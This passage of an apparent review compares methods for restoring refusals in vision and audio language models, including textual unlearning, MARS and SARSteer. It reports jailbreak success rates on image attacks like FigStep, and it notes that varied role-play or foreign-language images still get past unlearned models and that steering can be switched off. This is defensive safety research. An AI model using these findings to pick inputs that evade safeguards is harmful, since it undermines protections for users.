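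$L_{\text{harm}}$ is the usual loss on a harmful answer, and it is subtracted, so training makes that answer less likely. $L_{\text{refuse}}$ trains the model to refuse the same request, and $L_{\text{keep}}$ is a divergence that keeps the model's answers to harmless questions close to the original ones. Despite the name, this loss does not require the model to lose its harmful knowledge, since the model could satisfy all three terms by learning when to refuse.

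The training's effect carried over to images. The success rate of attacks on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 75.7% to 7.5% on one set of image attacks and from 37.5% to 1.8% on another. Accuracy on ordinary questions about images stayed at about 68%. A reward model's average score for answers to harmless typed questions fell from 0.49 to 0.31, so the answers may have become less appealing. The results don't include refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful, which is where this kind of training would most likely cause problems.

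Training took 2.2 hours, compared with about 14 for methods that used images. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that multimodal data offers no added benefit, but their results are less clear. Ordinary fine-tuning on a varied set of image attacks reduced the same two rates to 7.9% and 6.8%, although the second test used different examples from the same collection as the training data. Variety in the harmful requests may matter more than whether they include pictures, as the team also suggests.

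Lee and colleagues had much less success with DPO on text comparisons, which barely improved safety on images. The models, tests and training objectives all differ, so it's hard to say which of these made textual unlearning transfer better.

Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, independently repeated the text-only training on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS. The training transferred well to FigStep, where attack success fell below 5% for all three models. Across the study's experiments, unlearning reduced the share of answers that human annotators judged harmful by 36 percentage points.

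The transfer was much weaker on the team's own images of written requests, which use more varied styles, including role-play and other languages. The three models failed to refuse 58 to 69% of these requests, and Llama Guard rated 16 to 39% of the answers unsafe. The unsafe rates are probably underestimates, because Llama Guard missed 74% of the unlearned models' answers that the annotators judged unsafe.

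Balaji and colleagues say that these images recover most of the behavior that training had removed. But they give no results on these images from before unlearning, so it's unclear how much unlearning had improved the models' safety on them. Some of the prompts also have an academic framing, and answering those isn't always harmful.

Their proposed improvement, CrossInf, trains only the parts of the language model that most affect its response to non-text input. It reduced Llama Guard's unsafe ratings on these images to zero, but how often models failed to refuse depended heavily on how many parts were trained. Without CrossInf, InstructBLIP failed to refuse 57.7% of the images. With it, the rate was 13.5% at the setting they highlight and 63.5% at the setting they say they adopted for that model.

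### How the repairs compare

The table uses one model per method, and the safety figures come from different tests, so they don't rank the methods.

| Repair | What the builder needs | Model | Safety, before → after | Harmless requests | Other ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the image shift (Liu and colleagues) | typed requests, images without content | LLaVA-1.5-7B | attack success 61.5% → 3.2% | – | science questions 68.0% → 66.1% |
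| MARS (*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*) | typed requests, colored images | Qwen3-VL 8B | harmful photos refused 14.2% → 78.5% | photos refused 0.1% → 2.2% | exam questions unchanged |
| SARSteer (Lin and colleagues) | 200 synthetic recordings, a written refusal | Qwen2-Audio | attack success 51.6% → 10.8% | only in the balanced score, 70.2% → 80.0% | audio ability 7.43 → 7.53 |
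| Textual unlearning (Chakraborty and colleagues) | typed requests and answers, 2.2 hours of training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | attack success 37.5% → 1.8% | – | image questions 68.2% → 68.5% |

MARS looks like the most useful of these methods for a builder with a recent vision-language model to try, since its researchers tested current models on both harmless photos and general ability. The Qwen3.5 result is a good reason to repeat those tests before relying on MARS. Steering requires access to the model's activations, and anyone who downloads the parameters can switch it off, whereas unlearning changes the parameters themselves.

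### Was the safety already there?

If a signal learned from text makes a model refuse image or speech requests, this suggests that the model had inherited some safety behavior that those requests weren't triggering. Some repair methods support this conclusion more strongly than others.

MARS offers the best evidence. A direction computed from typed requests separates harmful photos from harmless ones well enough for Qwen3-VL to refuse 78.5% of the harmful photos and 2.2% of the harmless ones. The difference between these rates matters because a strong enough push toward refusal would make a model refuse more of any input. The model must already have represented something about the harm in those photos in a form similar to the one it uses for text.

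SARSteer gives weaker evidence of this kind because it applies its steering to every request. Textual unlearning teaches the model new refusals, so it shows that text and images share mechanisms inside the language model but gives little evidence of what the model had inherited.

The Qwen3-VL result may not show that refusal was inherited from the language backbone. MARS computed its directions in the finished models rather than the original backbones, so undisclosed safety training on images could also explain the result. LLaVA-1.5 is a better case for inheritance because its image training had no category of refusals. It refused only 33 of the 100 harmful typed requests used to compute its direction, but MARS still raised its refusals by 32 points on HADES and 28 points on harmful photos. Much of that increase probably came from its backbone, Vicuna, although the modest gains also suggest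 that a weak backbone limits what a repair can recover.

### Harm that only the picture or sound reveals

Most of these tests use harmful text in another form. Liu and colleagues typed the harmful request and attached an irrelevant photo. FigStep prints the request in the image, and Lin and colleagues used a synthesizer to read requests aloud. A model can pass such tests by recovering the words and treating them as typed text, which is where text safety should help most. The results may not carry over to requests whose words are harmless on their own.

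MARS is a partial exception. In one of its video tests, the user asks how to copy what someone in the video does to a cat in a pool. The text alone could be harmless, but the video shows someone forcibly holding the cat in the water. Qwen3-VL refused 88.2% of such requests after the repair, so a text direction can help even when the harm is mainly visual. InternVL3.5 refused only 11.9%, compared with 88.3% on HADES, whose images contain written cues. The researchers don't report refusals of harmless videos, so Qwen3-VL's high rate could include some over-refusal.

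The audio results don't address this problem. A child might ask a voice assistant how to mix a strong cocktail, or someone might ask how to keep a person quiet while muffled screams can be heard in the background. A transcript of either request could look harmless, and a steering vector can't supply the missing information about the speaker's age or the screams.
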